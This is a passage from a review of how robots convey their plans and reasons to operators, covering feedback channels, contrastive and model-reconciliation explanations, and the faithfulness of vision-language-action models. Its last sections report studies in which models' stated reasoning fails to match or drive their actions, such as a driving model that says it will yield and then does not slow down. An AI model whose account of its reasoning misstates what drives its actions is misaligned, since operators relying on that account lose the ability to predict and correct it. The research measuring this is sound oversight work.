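- boxes around all the objects, with names, colours and confidence scores;
- a spoken name, whenever the inferred object changed;
- a spoken list of the likely objects, with a percentage for each.

Participants also did the tasks with the software's help but no feedback, and with no help at all.

All four kinds of feedback worked better than help without feedback. The software's inferred target matched the participant's real one more of the time and changed less often. The four kinds did not differ significantly on these measures. A study of 25 people could easily miss a modest difference, but the result suggests that showing the inferred target matters more than how the robot shows it.

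Participants had much clearer preferences. They found the screen more helpful than speech for understanding the robot's plan, and said they trusted the robot more when it used the screen. The table shows the share who chose each version as their favourite.

| Feedback | Shelving | Sorting |
|---|---|---|
| Screen, one object | 24% | 48% |
| Screen, all objects with confidence | 52% | 16% |
| Speech, one object | 12% | 16% |
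| Speech, likely objects with confidence | 0% | 8% |
| Help without feedback | 8% | 4% |
| No help | 4% | 8% |

In the simple shelving task, about half of the participants preferred the detailed screen. In the cluttered sorting task, most of that preference shifted to the single box. One participant liked the confidence numbers while shelving but didn't look at them while sorting. This is awkward for designers, because the software is most likely to be unsure in clutter, so its confidence would be most worth knowing there. The single box was also the only feedback that significantly raised trust in the robot over help without feedback, and it did so only in the sorting task, where the average rating rose from 4.6 to 5.5 out of 7.

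The detailed speech did badly because it took too long to say. Belsare and colleagues' example sentence has 21 words and takes more than eight seconds. If the inferred target changes during that time, the sentence is out of date before it ends. A person can glance at just the part of a screen she needs, but she has to listen to a sentence in order. Participants wore headphones, so background noise was less of a problem than it would be in a warehouse.

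Screens have a drawback too, since the operator has to look away from the robot to read one. Liu and colleagues raise this objection in arguing for legible motion. Participants who liked the short spoken names gave it some support, saying the names let them keep their eyes on the task. The objection mostly disappears for an operator who is already watching a screen, such as a remote supervisor, but it is decisive for a packer with a tablet in her pocket. Gloves may also stop her from answering a question on a touchscreen.

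Putting the screen where the action will happen can reduce the looking back and forth. *Mirror Skin* proposes a display on the robot's surface that works like a selective mirror, showing the part of the person's body that the robot is about to touch. A lamp would probably need a complicated code to convey this.

### Projection and headsets

A projector displays the message on the floor or workbench, at the place it concerns. People don't have to work out the location from aisle numbers or map coordinates, and they can see the message without any equipment of their own. The image can be hard to read in sunlight, on shiny floors, or where parked carts or other objects break it up.

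A floor arrow can also be too short to warn an operator in time. At 1.5 metres per second, the robot in the earlier calculation had to announce its turn 7.5 metres before the corner. An arrow that covers only the next two metres of floor would still point straight ahead then, and would bend into aisle 6 less than a second and a half before the robot reached the corner. That may be enough time for someone to step aside, but an operator who wants to prevent the turn needs an earlier message on another channel. Most of the evidence that floor arrows are clear comes from pedestrians, who were not supervising a robot.

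An augmented-reality headset draws the robot's plan into the wearer's view of the real scene. It can show a whole route, or a transparent copy of a robot arm in the position it is about to reach. In *Communicating Robot Motion Intent with Augmented Reality* (2018), Walker and colleagues tested several ways of drawing a drone's planned flight for people working in the same space. Several of the designs made people more efficient than when they could see only which way the drone was facing.

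In a study published in full in 2019, Rosen and colleagues asked 32 people to judge whether a robot arm's planned movement would hit blocks on a table. When a headset displayed the movement, people were 16% more accurate and took 62% less time than with the better of the two alternatives, a flat screen and no display. This task is closer to an operator's job than those in most experiments in the field because participants had to find the fault in a plan before the robot carried it out, but they did nothing else at the same time.

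Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* that headsets are extra and often costly hardware, which makes them hard to use in many industrial settings. The wearer may also need a helmet and safety glasses. If the headset loses track of its position, it could draw the route in the wrong aisle, and a wrong route that looks solid may be more misleading than a vague beep. People without a headset, such as a technician who comes to clean the sensors, won't see the route at all.

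### Force through the controls

A robot can also make its intent felt by being easier to steer in one direction than in another. Chen, Xu and colleagues built this into shared control of an arm. While the software is unsure of the operator's target, it adds drag, which is weakest in the direction it has inferred. In their notation,

drag = K × (d₁ − d₂ cos φ) × speed

where φ is the angle between the operator's direction and the software's, K and d₁ are constants, and d₂ grows with confidence. With the study's settings (K = 10, d₁ = 2) and confidence at half the threshold, d₂ is 1. At 0.1 metres per second the drag is then 1 newton if the operator agrees with the software, 2 if she moves at right angles to its direction and 3 if she moves directly against it. Once confidence passes the threshold, the drag gives way to a spring-like pull that actively guides the arm.

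The same method can convey a limit that the operator can't see. As the arm nears a position where its joints would become hard to control, it resists movement in that direction. If it gets closer still, it steers away.

Twelve people, nine of them with a background in robotics, used the system to pick up stationery. Sometimes they kept to one target, and sometimes they switched once or went back and forth. They finished faster with force guidance than with ordinary shared control, and their commands agreed more closely with the robot's. Ordinary shared control produced no more agreement than steering without help, and less when people went back and forth. Ten of the twelve preferred the version with guidance.

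It isn't clear how much of this was communication. The guidance helps steer the arm as well as showing the software's target, so people might have finished faster without understanding what it showed. "Agreement" also rises if the operator gives in, which is bad if the software has the wrong target. Participants did report that they could perceive and understand the robot's cues, which is some evidence that they noticed a message. The experiment did not compare the guidance with a screen or speech.

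Force feedback requires no reading and leaves the operator's eyes and ears free. But it can't convey the robot's reasons, and it only works while someone is steering, so it doesn't help a supervisor who is overseeing twelve robots from a keyboard. An ordinary game controller's stick doesn't push back, so the operator has to notice that the arm is responding sluggishly.

### Combining channels

*Designing Intent* recommends pairing channels, such as a flashing light with a beep, so that one can get through if the other fails. Suppose an operator misses the light 30% of the time and the beep 20% of the time. She would miss both only 6% of the time if the failures were independent, but often they aren't, since someone absorbed in an urgent repair is likely to miss both.

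Combined channels can also carry different parts of the message. For example, a tone can get the operator's attention, an arrow can show the place, and text can give the reason. This makes better use of each channel than repeating the whole message in all three, but an operator who misses one channel loses part of the message. Information that someone needs to stay safe should therefore appear in at least two channels.

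Schreiter and colleagues ran the largest comparison of this kind, although their audience was the public. The advantage of their talking humanoid over a strip of lights depended on the message.

| Message | Lights | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Request for attention | 39% | 85% |
| Turn | 33% | 77% |
| Fault | 77% | 91% |

(The figures are the shares of people who identified the message correctly.)

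The team recommends simple lights for the robot's state and combined signals for its intended movements. This is reasonable because lights are much cheaper, but the humanoid was significantly better at communicating faults too.

The humanoid used several channels at once, so the experiment can't show which of them produced the result. The team did remove speech from one message, in which the robot was stuck behind an obstacle, and the share of people who said that it was reporting an error fell from 54% to 28%. Red lights alone scored 77% on the same message. The scoring probably understates how well people understood the silent humanoid, because many took its gestures for a request for attention, and a robot that needs someone to move an obstacle is requesting attention.

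Channels can also contradict each other. Cohen and colleagues deliberately included such cases in their videos, such as a text announcing a right turn while the robot's body turned left. On a working robot this could happen by accident. When the planner switches from aisle 6 to aisle 7, the floor arrow may change immediately while the loudspeaker is still saying "Turning into aisle 6". All the channels should use the same version of the plan, and a new plan should interrupt any announcement of the old one. If two signals still disagree, the robot should stop until they match, because the operator can't tell which is right.

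### Matching the message to the channel

None of these experiments compares all the channels on the same task, and *Designing Intent* notes that researchers still need to compare them systematically across situations and roles. The strongest results for screens, speech, legible motion and force come from people who were steering an arm in a laboratory. Those for lights and combined signals come largely from people who watched without a task to do. There is least evidence on operators who are busy with other work, wear protective gear or oversee several robots, and on technicians who clean and repair them. The matches below are therefore based partly on what each channel can physically convey.

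| Message | Best channel | Main weakness | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Look at the robot" | Tone, with a flash for people in ear defenders | Doesn't show what will happen | Thin for operators |
| Next movement, to someone nearby | Floor arrow or turn light, after a tone | Glare, obstacles, short range | Mostly from pedestrians |
| Which object the arm will take | Box around it on a screen; legible motion if she has no screen | Looking away; viewpoint | Good in the laboratory, with few objects |
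| Exact path of an arm | Headset | Cost, fit with safety gear, tracking errors | Promising but old |
| Next action or whole task | Short text on a screen | She has to be looking at it | Little with busy operators |
| Reason for a change of plan | Text, or one short sentence if her eyes are busy | Speech is slow and hard to recheck | Thin |
| Confidence | Screen, with details on request | Ignored in clutter | One study of 25 people |
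| Fault or blocked path | Light, plus text that says which | Red has several meanings | Fair for the light, thin for the pair |
| Preferred direction while she steers | Force or legible motion | May steer her towards the wrong target | Two small studies |
| "Proceed slowly or wait?" | Tone, then a screen with buttons | Gloves; delay | No direct test |

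## How can a robot explain why it will act?

A useful reason for a planned action usually explains why the robot chose it over what the operator expected. Suppose the operator expected the robot to go through aisle 4 and reads that it will take aisle 6. "A pallet blocks aisle 4" explains the change of route, whereas "to fetch box 212" is true but doesn't help her, because aisle 4 also leads to the box. Researchers call the helpful kind of reason a contrastive explanation, and the alternative that the person had in mind the "foil".

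People seem to want a robot's reasons mostly when its behavior surprises them. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) describes a survey about household robots that behaved unexpectedly, in which people who were more surprised were more likely to want an explanation. A robot that takes the route its operator expects may not need to give a reason.

### Leaving out what both options share

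Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, shows how software can shorten an explanation by dropping every goal, condition and choice that doesn't bear on the difference between what it did and the alternative it was asked about. ("BDI" stands for belief, desire and intention, a common way to structure such software.) In his example, a software agent gets coffee from the kitchen, which requires a staff card. The full answer to "Why did you get your own card?" has six parts, including the goal of getting kitchen coffee, the fact that a colleague with a coffee machine was out, and a preference for kitchen coffee over coffee from a shop. The answer to "Why your own card instead of a colleague's?" has only two parts, which are that the agent had its own card and that it prefers using that to borrowing one.

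Winikoff found that shorter explanations did better than full ones on only some measures. He analysed answers from 104 people, who read about three actions by a pancake-making robot and three by a search-and-rescue drone. One group got full explanations, one got shorter, contrastive explanations and one got none. The contrastive group trusted the systems more than the full-explanation group did, with median ratings out of 5 of 3.5 against 3.0 for the robot and 3.67 against 3.17 for the drone. But neither group's trust differed significantly from the trust of people who got no explanation. In two of the six scenarios, people who read the full explanation were less sure that the system had acted correctly than people who got no explanation.

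Participants preferred the contrastive version in two scenarios and the full version in two others. Winikoff suspects that a badly chosen foil partly explains this mixed result. One explanation covered only why the robot had flipped a pancake with a spatula instead of tossing it, and so left out that the pancake was ready to flip. Someone who had never thought of tossing it would have found that answer odd.

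An earlier experiment had more favourable results. In *Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations*, Chen, Boggess and Feng (2020) tested contrastive explanations of robots' plans on 100 people online and reported better understanding, more trust and less mental effort.

### Correcting the operator's picture of the situation

To choose the right fact, the software needs some estimate of what the operator already knows. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) bases its method on such an estimate. The robot's software holds its own model and an estimate of the operator's. Each contains the current situation, the goal and the possible actions, with their conditions, effects and costs. A plan that is best in the robot's model can look foolish in the operator's. Model reconciliation means correcting the operator's model until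 the plan makes sense there too.

An explanation is "complete" if it satisfies

C(π, M) = C*(M)

where π is the robot's plan, M is the operator's model after the corrections, C is the cost of the plan in that model and C* is the cost of the cheapest plan there. The software looks for the smallest set of corrections that achieves this.

In the warehouse, suppose three routes lead to shelf C: 30 metres through aisle 4, 45 metres through aisle 6 and 60 metres through aisle 7. The robot's model contains four facts that the operator doesn't know:

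- A pallet blocks aisle 4.
- Cleaners have closed aisle 7.
- Box 305 is now on shelf D.
- The battery is at 60%.

The search starts from the operator's uncorrected model. In that model, the best route is aisle 4, at 30 metres, so the robot's plan looks 15 metres too long. The software then tries each correction separately and recomputes the best route.

| Correction | Best route in the operator's corrected model | Does it match the robot's plan? |
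|---|---|---|
| None | Aisle 4, 30 m | No |
| Pallet in aisle 4 | Aisle 6, 45 m | Yes |
| Aisle 7 closed | Aisle 4, 30 m | No |
| Box 305 moved | Aisle 4, 30 m | No |
| Battery at 60% | Aisle 4, 30 m | No |

The pallet is enough of an explanation, so the search stops and the display shows "A pallet blocks aisle 4." The software would probably find this correction quickly, because it first tries corrections that concern either the robot's plan or the plan the operator expects, and the location of box 305 affects neither plan.

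If no single correction works, the software tries pairs, then sets of three. Suppose the operator also remembers a 35-metre route through aisle 5 and doesn't know that a new rack blocks it. Once she learned about the pallet, she would expect the robot to use aisle 5. The smallest complete explanation would then have two parts, the pallet and the rack.

The search can become very slow. Ten differences between the models can form 1,024 sets of corrections. In one group of tests by Chakraborti and colleagues, the search took 2 to 19 seconds with three differences, but 48 seconds to nearly two hours with ten. Computers are faster now, but the number of sets still doubles with every added difference. A robot that announces its turns five seconds ahead would have to limit the search, for example to blocked and closed aisles.

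### Why one fact is better than a full list

If the software skipped the search and showed all four facts, the message would be 22 words long. At four words a second, it would take 5.5 seconds to read, which is longer than the five-second lead time in the earlier calculation. "A pallet blocks aisle 4" takes 1.25 seconds. With the longer message, the operator would also have to work out which fact mattered, and she might wonder how the battery was relevant.

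Listing only the facts about the planned route doesn't work either. The robot plans to go through aisle 6, so the list would omit the pallet in aisle 4.

The search shortens the explanation more when fewer of the differences are relevant. In two of the three types of planning problem that Chakraborti and colleagues tried, the smallest explanation contained one to three of the ten differences. In the third, it contained four or all of the five differences, so the search barely shortened it.

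The smallest explanation can also fail when the operator learns something else. Chakraborti and colleagues give the example of Fetch, a mobile robot with one arm, which has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives. Tucking the arm lowers the torso automatically. If an operator expects the robot to drive off immediately, "It must tuck its arm before moving" explains the extra step. But if she later learns that the torso must also be down, she will expect a separate lowering step, and the plan will look wrong again. A longer explanation that mentions the torso at the start avoids this. It is probably worth the extra words during training, when an operator has time to read and will work with the robot for months.

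Sometimes two explanations are equally short. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) notes that people value such explanations differently even when they are equivalent in theory, so a robot can't choose which one to show just by counting the facts in each.

### How people used these explanations

*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018) reports two studies in which the same group tested the method on people in a simulated search-and-rescue mission. In the first, 22 people played the robot and explained its route to a teammate with an outdated map. Twelve only had to convince the teammate that the route was correct and the best available, and they mostly marked every difference between the maps. The other ten also had to use as little information as possible, and they mostly gave the smallest complete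 explanation. People can evidently produce such explanations, but may not do so unless asked to be brief. The first twelve may have listed everything because the maps had few differences and nobody was in a hurry.

In the second study, 27 people played the commander outside the building. They saw a map that might be out of date and a route the robot proposed, and had to judge whether the route was the best one or merely workable. They gained 50 points for a correct answer, lost 20 for a wrong one and lost 5 for asking for an explanation. Most of those who asked for an explanation then judged the route correctly.

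This is good evidence that people can use corrections to a map, but weaker evidence that the corrections help them supervise. Participants believed they would lose 400 points for accepting an impossible route, but none of the routes was impossible, so the study can't show whether a convincing explanation would also lead people to accept a bad plan.

The studies also found that explaining a plan differs from explaining a past action. Suppose the operator believes that scaffolding still blocks aisle 6. If she has already seen the robot drive through it, she can work out that the scaffolding has gone. Before the trip she can't, so the message has to include "Aisle 6 is clear again" as well as the information about the pallet. Explanations given before an action may therefore need to be longer, although the operator has less time to read them.

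### Choosing a plan that needs no explanation

A robot can also avoid having to explain itself by doing what the operator expects. Researchers call such a plan "explicable". In the warehouse, the robot can't do this while the pallet blocks aisle 4, the expected route. But if aisle 4 were only crowded, and took 90 seconds instead of the 60 seconds through aisle 6, the robot could still use it. The operator wouldn't need an explanation, but every trip would take 30 seconds longer.

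The 2018 study measured this drawback in the simulated mission. It also included compromise plans, which were closer to the person's expectations and required a shorter explanation.

| Plan | Average cost of the plan | Average number of corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Best for the robot | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| Compromise | 8.5 | 1 |
| What the person expects | 16 | 0 |

The expected plans have almost three times the plan cost of the best ones, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how much trouble explanations cause the operator. If reading one correction is as much trouble as *w* extra units of plan cost, the total is 5.5 + 2.5*w* for the robot's best plan, 8.5 + *w* for the compromise and 16 for the expected plan. The best plan has the lowest total when *w* is below 2, the compromise when it is between 2 and 7.5, and the expected plan when it is above 7.5. The averages come from different sets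 of maps, so this only illustrates the trade-off. A supervisor with twelve robots might have a high *w*, and a technician investigating a fault a low one.

Participants still asked for an explanation about a third of the time, even when the route was already the best on their own map. The method assumes that a person with the right facts can work out the best plan, but people often can't, or aren't sure that they have. The scoring also encouraged caution, since asking for an explanation lost participants only 5 points.

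A robot that follows the operator's mistaken expectations also leaves them uncorrected, a drawback the table doesn't include. If she doesn't learn that aisle 4 is crowded, she may send a colleague through it with a heavy cart.

### Describing learned behaviour in words

Model reconciliation needs a planner that works with explicit facts and costs. A learned policy, usually a neural network that picks the robot's actions, has neither, so researchers mostly describe patterns in its behaviour.

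*Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation* (Hayes and Shah, 2017) presented an early system for automatically explaining a robot's behavior. The system wrote descriptions of the robot's policy and answered general and specific questions about it. It worked with hand-written rules and learned controllers, and was meant to help non-experts diagnose faults. Because it relied on sentence templates, it could express only what its designers had foreseen.

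Large language models removed that limit. In *SySLLM*, Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) recorded 50 runs of a simulated agent that had to find a key and unlock a door. Their software turned each observation and action into a sentence, and a language model summarised the log. According to one summary, the agent moved forward until it met an obstacle and kept to the wall on its right. An operator who knew this about a robot could predict many of its turns without getting a message about each one.

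Of 192 participants, 75.5% preferred these text summaries to a video of selected moments. But those with text were not significantly better than those with video at identifying which of three short clips showed the agent described in the summary. They were still significantly more confident for one agent.

Summaries may help more when several machines work together. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) reports a study in which 20 people answered questions about how a team of agents coordinated its tasks. They got 4.25 out of 6 right with the paper's summaries and 3.1 with an older kind. A supervisor of twelve robots could read such a summary before a shift, but it wouldn't tell her why one robot was about to turn into aisle 6.

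To explain a single action, the language model needs more specific information. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no tests, to imitate the agent's policy. For each action, their software extracted the tests that led to it, and a language model put them into words. They compared this method with giving the language model examples of the agent's behaviour, or only a description of the task.

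The tree helped most when the situation was ambiguous. In a simulated rescue mission, the language model tended to predict that an agent would clear rubble as soon as it found any, but some agents explored every room first. When one of these agents made a move that fitted both strategies, the model identified the right strategy in 90% of cases with the tree and in none without it. So a plausible explanation based on what robots usually do can be wrong about a particular robot.

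Zhang and colleagues then asked 29 people to predict an agent's next action, first without an explanation and then with one. The odds of a correct prediction were four times as high with the tree-based explanations as with none, and about the same as with explanations by a human expert. They were 14 times as high as with explanations based on examples of behaviour, which suggests that the examples made people's predictions worse. Participants also couldn't reliably spot invented facts in the explanations, so a manufacturer can't count on operators to catch them. A separate problem is that even a reason that sounds accurate may not be the one that determined the action.

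A study from October 2026 tested reasons during actual movement. Young, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots*, had a four-legged robot guide 12 people along a hallway with chairs and pedestrians in it. Two participants were blind or visually impaired and the other ten wore eye masks. A language model wrote spoken messages of at most eight words, such as "Chair on left, moving right", in three versions:

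- obstacles only, every three seconds;
- obstacles and the planned path, every three seconds;
- obstacles and the planned path, with a longer record of recent obstacles, every two seconds.

The second version generally got the highest ratings for trust and satisfaction. This supports giving the reason together with the action and suggests that more talking doesn't help. But the third version differed from the second in both frequency and the length of its record, so either could be the cause. The study also collected only ratings and didn't test prediction.

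Language models can also make formal explanations easier to read. *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models* (2026) describes software that uses a language model to shorten facts from a robot's knowledge base. Most results were clearer than the originals, but at least one was unusually long and very hard to read. A display for urgent messages would need a strict length limit, like the one the guide robot had.

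### What if the software is wrong about what the operator knows?

The most serious objection to model reconciliation is that nobody can give the robot a copy of the operator's beliefs. Chakraborti and colleagues assumed in 2017 that the software had her model, but acknowledged that in practice it would have to learn it. If the software wrongly assumes that she knows about the pallet, it will leave out the one fact she needs, whereas the opposite mistake will waste about a second of her time. The first mistake is usually worse, so the software should include a fact when it is unclear whether she knows it.

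A robot can explain its plan by comparing it with the one the user expected. In *RADAR-X* (2020), the user tells the planning software which plan she expected, and the software looks for the smallest correction to her understanding that shows why the robot's plan is better. It doesn't have to rule out every other plan, so the explanation can be shorter, but the software still needs a model of the user. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) turns a question such as "Why not aisle 4?" into a rule that the robot must use aisle 4, makes a new plan under that rule and compares the two plans. The answer might be "No route exists" or "That would take 30 seconds longer."

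A contrastive answer, which compares the robot's action with an alternative, can still leave out what in the robot's surroundings led to the choice. In *Towards Personalized Explanation of Robot Path Planning via User Feedback* (2020), a user asks why the robot moves east, and the software replies that moving east is part of the best plan for the shortest route, while another action can't guarantee that route. An operator who got this answer would know that the planner had compared the options, but she wouldn't know if, for example, a pallet was blocking the other way.

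The software can also learn from what people say. *Personalised Explanations in Long-term Human-Robot Interactions* (2025) describes a system in which one language model writes an explanation and a second adapts it to what the user already knows. In *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026), the software needs no stored model of the user because it uses the user's question to find where their understanding differs from the robot's. If users ask why a wheelchair-mounted arm can't grasp the "greenish cup", they evidently expect the robot to have detected one. The software then checks its list of known objects, its possible actions and its record of the scene until it finds the mismatch.

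Besch and colleagues tested this on 40 recorded situations, three times each. The software explained missing objects correctly every time and unmet conditions 79% of the time. Some errors occurred because the robot's database listed a kitchen cabinet under its IKEA product name, which the language model sometimes took for a bag. Adding a dictionary of unusual names raised the accuracy for unmet conditions to 92%. The team has not yet tested whether users find the explanations helpful.

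In this system the user can also correct the robot. If it reports that the microwave is closed and she replies that it's open, the software changes its record. This deals with a weakness in the original theory, which assumes the robot's model is correct. *Progressive Explanation Generation for Human-robot Teaming* (2019) makes the same assumption but adds that an explanation may expose an error in the robot's model. Exposing such errors may be the best reason to give explanations to a supervisor who can see that the "pallet" is only a sheet of plastic.

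But she can be wrong too. If she says aisle 4 is clear because it was clear this morning, a robot that accepted her correction would drive up to the pallet. A safer robot would look again and show her the camera image.

The last option is for the robot to explain only when the operator asks, so she doesn't have to read reasons she doesn't need. But saying "Why not aisle 4?" takes about 1.6 seconds and reading the answer takes 1.25, so the minimum warning she needs before a turn rises from 5 seconds to almost 8, even if the software answers instantly. At 1.5 metres per second, the robot would have to announce its turn nearly 12 metres before the corner. Waiting until the operator seems confused is slower still. *Joint Mind Modeling for Explanation Generation in Complex Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks* (2020) tested one version of a robot that explained itself after the user had done nothing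 for 9.3 seconds.

Explanations on request therefore suit plans that the operator reads well in advance, or robots that wait for her before moving. For an imminent turn, the software could use the robot's usual route as a rough estimate of what she expects. It would then show a short reason whenever the robot departs from that route, and she could request the details.

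## Does the robot do what it says it will do?

Faithfulness is the match between what a robot says about its plan or reasons and what in fact determines its action. Suppose the operator's screen shows "Turning into aisle 6. Aisle 4 blocked." The message could fail in three ways:

- a mismatch, in which the robot turns into aisle 7 and was always going to;
- an outdated announcement, in which the robot was going to take aisle 6 when it sent the message, but has since replanned without giving notice;
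- a false reason, in which the robot takes aisle 6 as announced, but would have done so without the pallet.

When the robot enters aisle 7, the operator can see that something is wrong, but she can't tell whether the announcement was outdated or never matched the robot's plan. A false reason can go unnoticed for months because the robot keeps doing what it announced. This becomes a problem when she relies on the reason. If she believes that the robot avoids blocked aisles, she may leave a trolley in aisle 6 and expect the robot to go round.

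### Why a planner can show its real plan

With a conventional route planner, the software that steers the wheels and the display can both read the same stored list of steps, so barring a programming error, the display will show the plan the steering software is using. An engineer can also easily check the robot's stated reason for its route by deleting the pallet from the map, running the planner again and seeing whether the new route uses aisle 4. The robot may still end up elsewhere if its wheels slip or its map is wrong, but the message will have described the plan accurately.

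A basic vision-language-action model has no such list to display. The cause of the robot's move toward aisle 6 is somewhere in the network's parameters and may not be a route. To show the operator a sentence about what the robot will do, a developer has to train the model to write one, then test whether the robot's movement depends on it.

### Text before movement

*Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024) introduced the usual approach. "Chain of thought" is the reasoning that a language model writes out before its answer. The researchers trained a robot model to write a plan, the current sub-task, the next motion and some visual details before each action, which slows the robot down. They made the training text by having other models label recordings of robots. The model therefore learned to write descriptions that fit the movements, but it may not use those descriptions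 to produce them.

Early evidence suggested that the text could have some influence. According to *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026), success on the hardest tasks rose from 32% to 80% when the researchers rewrote the text using human feedback.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a system that writes text at two levels. When told to pack a suitcase for London, a planning model looks up the weather and sends an action model instructions such as "pack the rain jacket into the luggage". The action model breaks these into steps that last a few seconds, and sometimes into motions such as "move the gripper to the left". It adds this text to its input before it moves. The developers report that people can read the text to predict the robot's next steps, but present this as a qualitative observation.

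The successors keep the two models separate. In Gemini Robotics 2, the planning model handles conversation with people, coordinates the action model and tracks progress until the task is done (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). Google DeepMind announced the latest version in November (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*), and UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots* describes the same division of work. An operator's screen could show the actual instructions the planning model sends to the action model, but the action model may not follow them.

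Other models from 2026 produce different outputs before they move. The small model in *CoTinyVLA* (2026) writes a plan once per task and, before each burst of movement, a short note on the current phase, the gripper and the next action. The model in *ThinkingVLA* (2026) alternates sentences with predicted images of the scene. Instead of words, the model in *ACoT-VLA* (2026) produces a rough path for the arm, which a headset could display, and hidden features that people cannot read.

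In some systems, the text has no effect on the movement. For *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) looked for driving models whose stated reasoning they could edit, but had to exclude OmniDrive because its path planner never receives the reasoning.

| System | Output before the movement | Does it feed the movement? |
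|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics 1.5 | Instructions, then short steps and motions | Yes, at both levels |
| CoTinyVLA | One plan per task, a note per burst | Yes |
| ThinkingVLA | Sentences and predicted images | Yes, but the model can skip them |
| ACoT-VLA | Rough path, hidden features | Yes, but only the path is readable |
| ORION (driving) | Questions and answers about the scene | Only through a numerical summary |
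| OmniDrive (driving) | Written reasoning | No |

A "yes" in the last column means only that the text can influence the movement. *ARC* (2026) points out that a model can learn to write the right text and still choose its actions from the camera images.

### What happens when researchers change the text

The most direct test is to alter the text and see whether the robot's movement changes. Trinh and colleagues did this with DeepThinkVLA, a research model that writes a few sentences before each burst of ten small movements. They used ten tabletop tasks, such as turning on a stove, in one simulated scene. Their software corrupted the text by replacing each object's name with that of another object, so "turn on the stove" could become "turn on the cream cheese box". They ran 600 trials in each of four conditions.

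| Instruction | Plan text | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 97.3% |
| Correct | Wrong objects | 76.5% |
| Wrong objects | Written from the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Wrong objects | Correct | 59.3% |

In the last row, restoring the right object's name in the plan text raised success by almost 48 percentage points. The plan text was the only way that name could affect the robot's movement, so this shows that the text influenced the robot's actions. The team had expected a larger gain, to within 15 points of the clean trials.

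In about three-quarters of the trials in the second row, however, the robot completed the commanded task while its plan text named the wrong objects. An operator who read "cream cheese box" and pressed stop would usually have interrupted a correct action.

Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, examined the same model's smaller movements. When the model wrote that the robot would grasp or release something, the robot's fingers moved in the stated direction in 9.0% of cases, in the opposite direction in 14.9%, and by no more than 2 millimetres in 76.1%. The 76.1% may overstate the problem, because the model can mention a grasp while the arm is still on its way. But when the fingers did move, they went in the stated direction only 37.5% of the time. After a stated release, the gripper closed nearly three times as often as it opened.

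The researchers then replaced the text in 100 simulated trials. The robot succeeded in 86% of them with its original text, 89% with corrected text, 91% with the stated action reversed, 90% with gibberish and 91% with no text. None of these differences was significant, though the experiment could have missed an effect of up to about 10 percentage points. The edits changed the gripper's commands in roughly a fifth to a quarter of cases, but not in the direction the new text stated.

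These two studies conflict less than they seem to. In Trinh and colleagues' scene, all ten tasks are possible, so the robot can't tell from the camera image which one to do and has to rely on words. In three other sets of tasks, where words matter less, wrong object names lowered success by only 3 to 6 points, a drop too small for Karnik and colleagues' test to detect. A shelf with boxes 212 and 305 side by side is more like Trinh and colleagues' scene. If a warehouse robot behaved like DeepThinkVLA, its text might be a fair guide to which box it will take, but a poor one to what its hand will do next. This is a guess based on one model in simulation.

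Research on language models suggests why a robot's written reasoning is only loosely tied to its actions. Trinh and colleagues cite work that found that written reasoning is most revealing when a model can't do the task without it. A robot that can act on its camera images alone doesn't need written reasoning, and DeepThinkVLA performed at least as well without it.

### Accurate text and influential text

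Driving models have had some of the most thorough tests, although road vehicles fall outside the Machinery Regulation. Manalu and colleagues edited the stated reasoning of four driving models and measured how far each model's planned path moved. They subtracted the effect of a harmless paraphrase, then compared the result with the effect of blanking the cameras.

Changing the meaning of the text moved the path of Alpamayo-1.5, an Nvidia model, 14% to 19% as much as blanking the cameras did. For two other models, AutoVLA and ORION, changing the meaning had an average effect of about 3%, while deleting the text or replacing it with filler had an effect of about 16%. These two models evidently needed some text in its usual place, but its content mattered little.

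The team also checked whether unedited text matched the path. They took the scenes in which a model's text included a plan to go left or right, and recorded which side the model's path ended on.

| Model | Scenes | Path ended on the stated side |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, first set of scenes | 202 | 187 (93%) |
| AutoVLA, second set | 74 | 66 (89%) |
| Alpamayo-R1 (an earlier version) | 121 | 59 (49%) |
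| Alpamayo-1.5 | 155 | 71 (46%) |

AutoVLA's text predicted the vehicle's path better than Alpamayo-1.5's did, even though its content had little effect on the path. Presumably the model derived both the text and the path from the same images. Alpamayo-1.5's text had more influence on the path but predicted which side it would end on no better than chance. The test may understate Alpamayo-1.5's accuracy, because a small nudge to the left on a road that bends right could still end on the right. Even so, AutoVLA would be more useful to an operator who only wants to know where the vehicle will go, while Alpamayo-1.5 would better suit an engineer who wants to correct the vehicle by editing its reasoning.

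Alpamayo-1.5's text seems to affect its speed more than its direction. Karnik and colleagues used software that nudged the model towards more accurate reasoning. In 300 difficult simulated drives, statements about braking or yielding more than doubled, the total slowing after them nearly tripled, and collisions fell from 15.3% to 10.7% of drives. But when Foutter, Cercola and colleagues edited a falling cyclist into a road scene for *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026), Alpamayo-1.5 said it would yield, then steered without slowing down. In a single scene probed for *CausalDriveBench* (2026), contradictory reasons did not change its path.

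### When silence would be better

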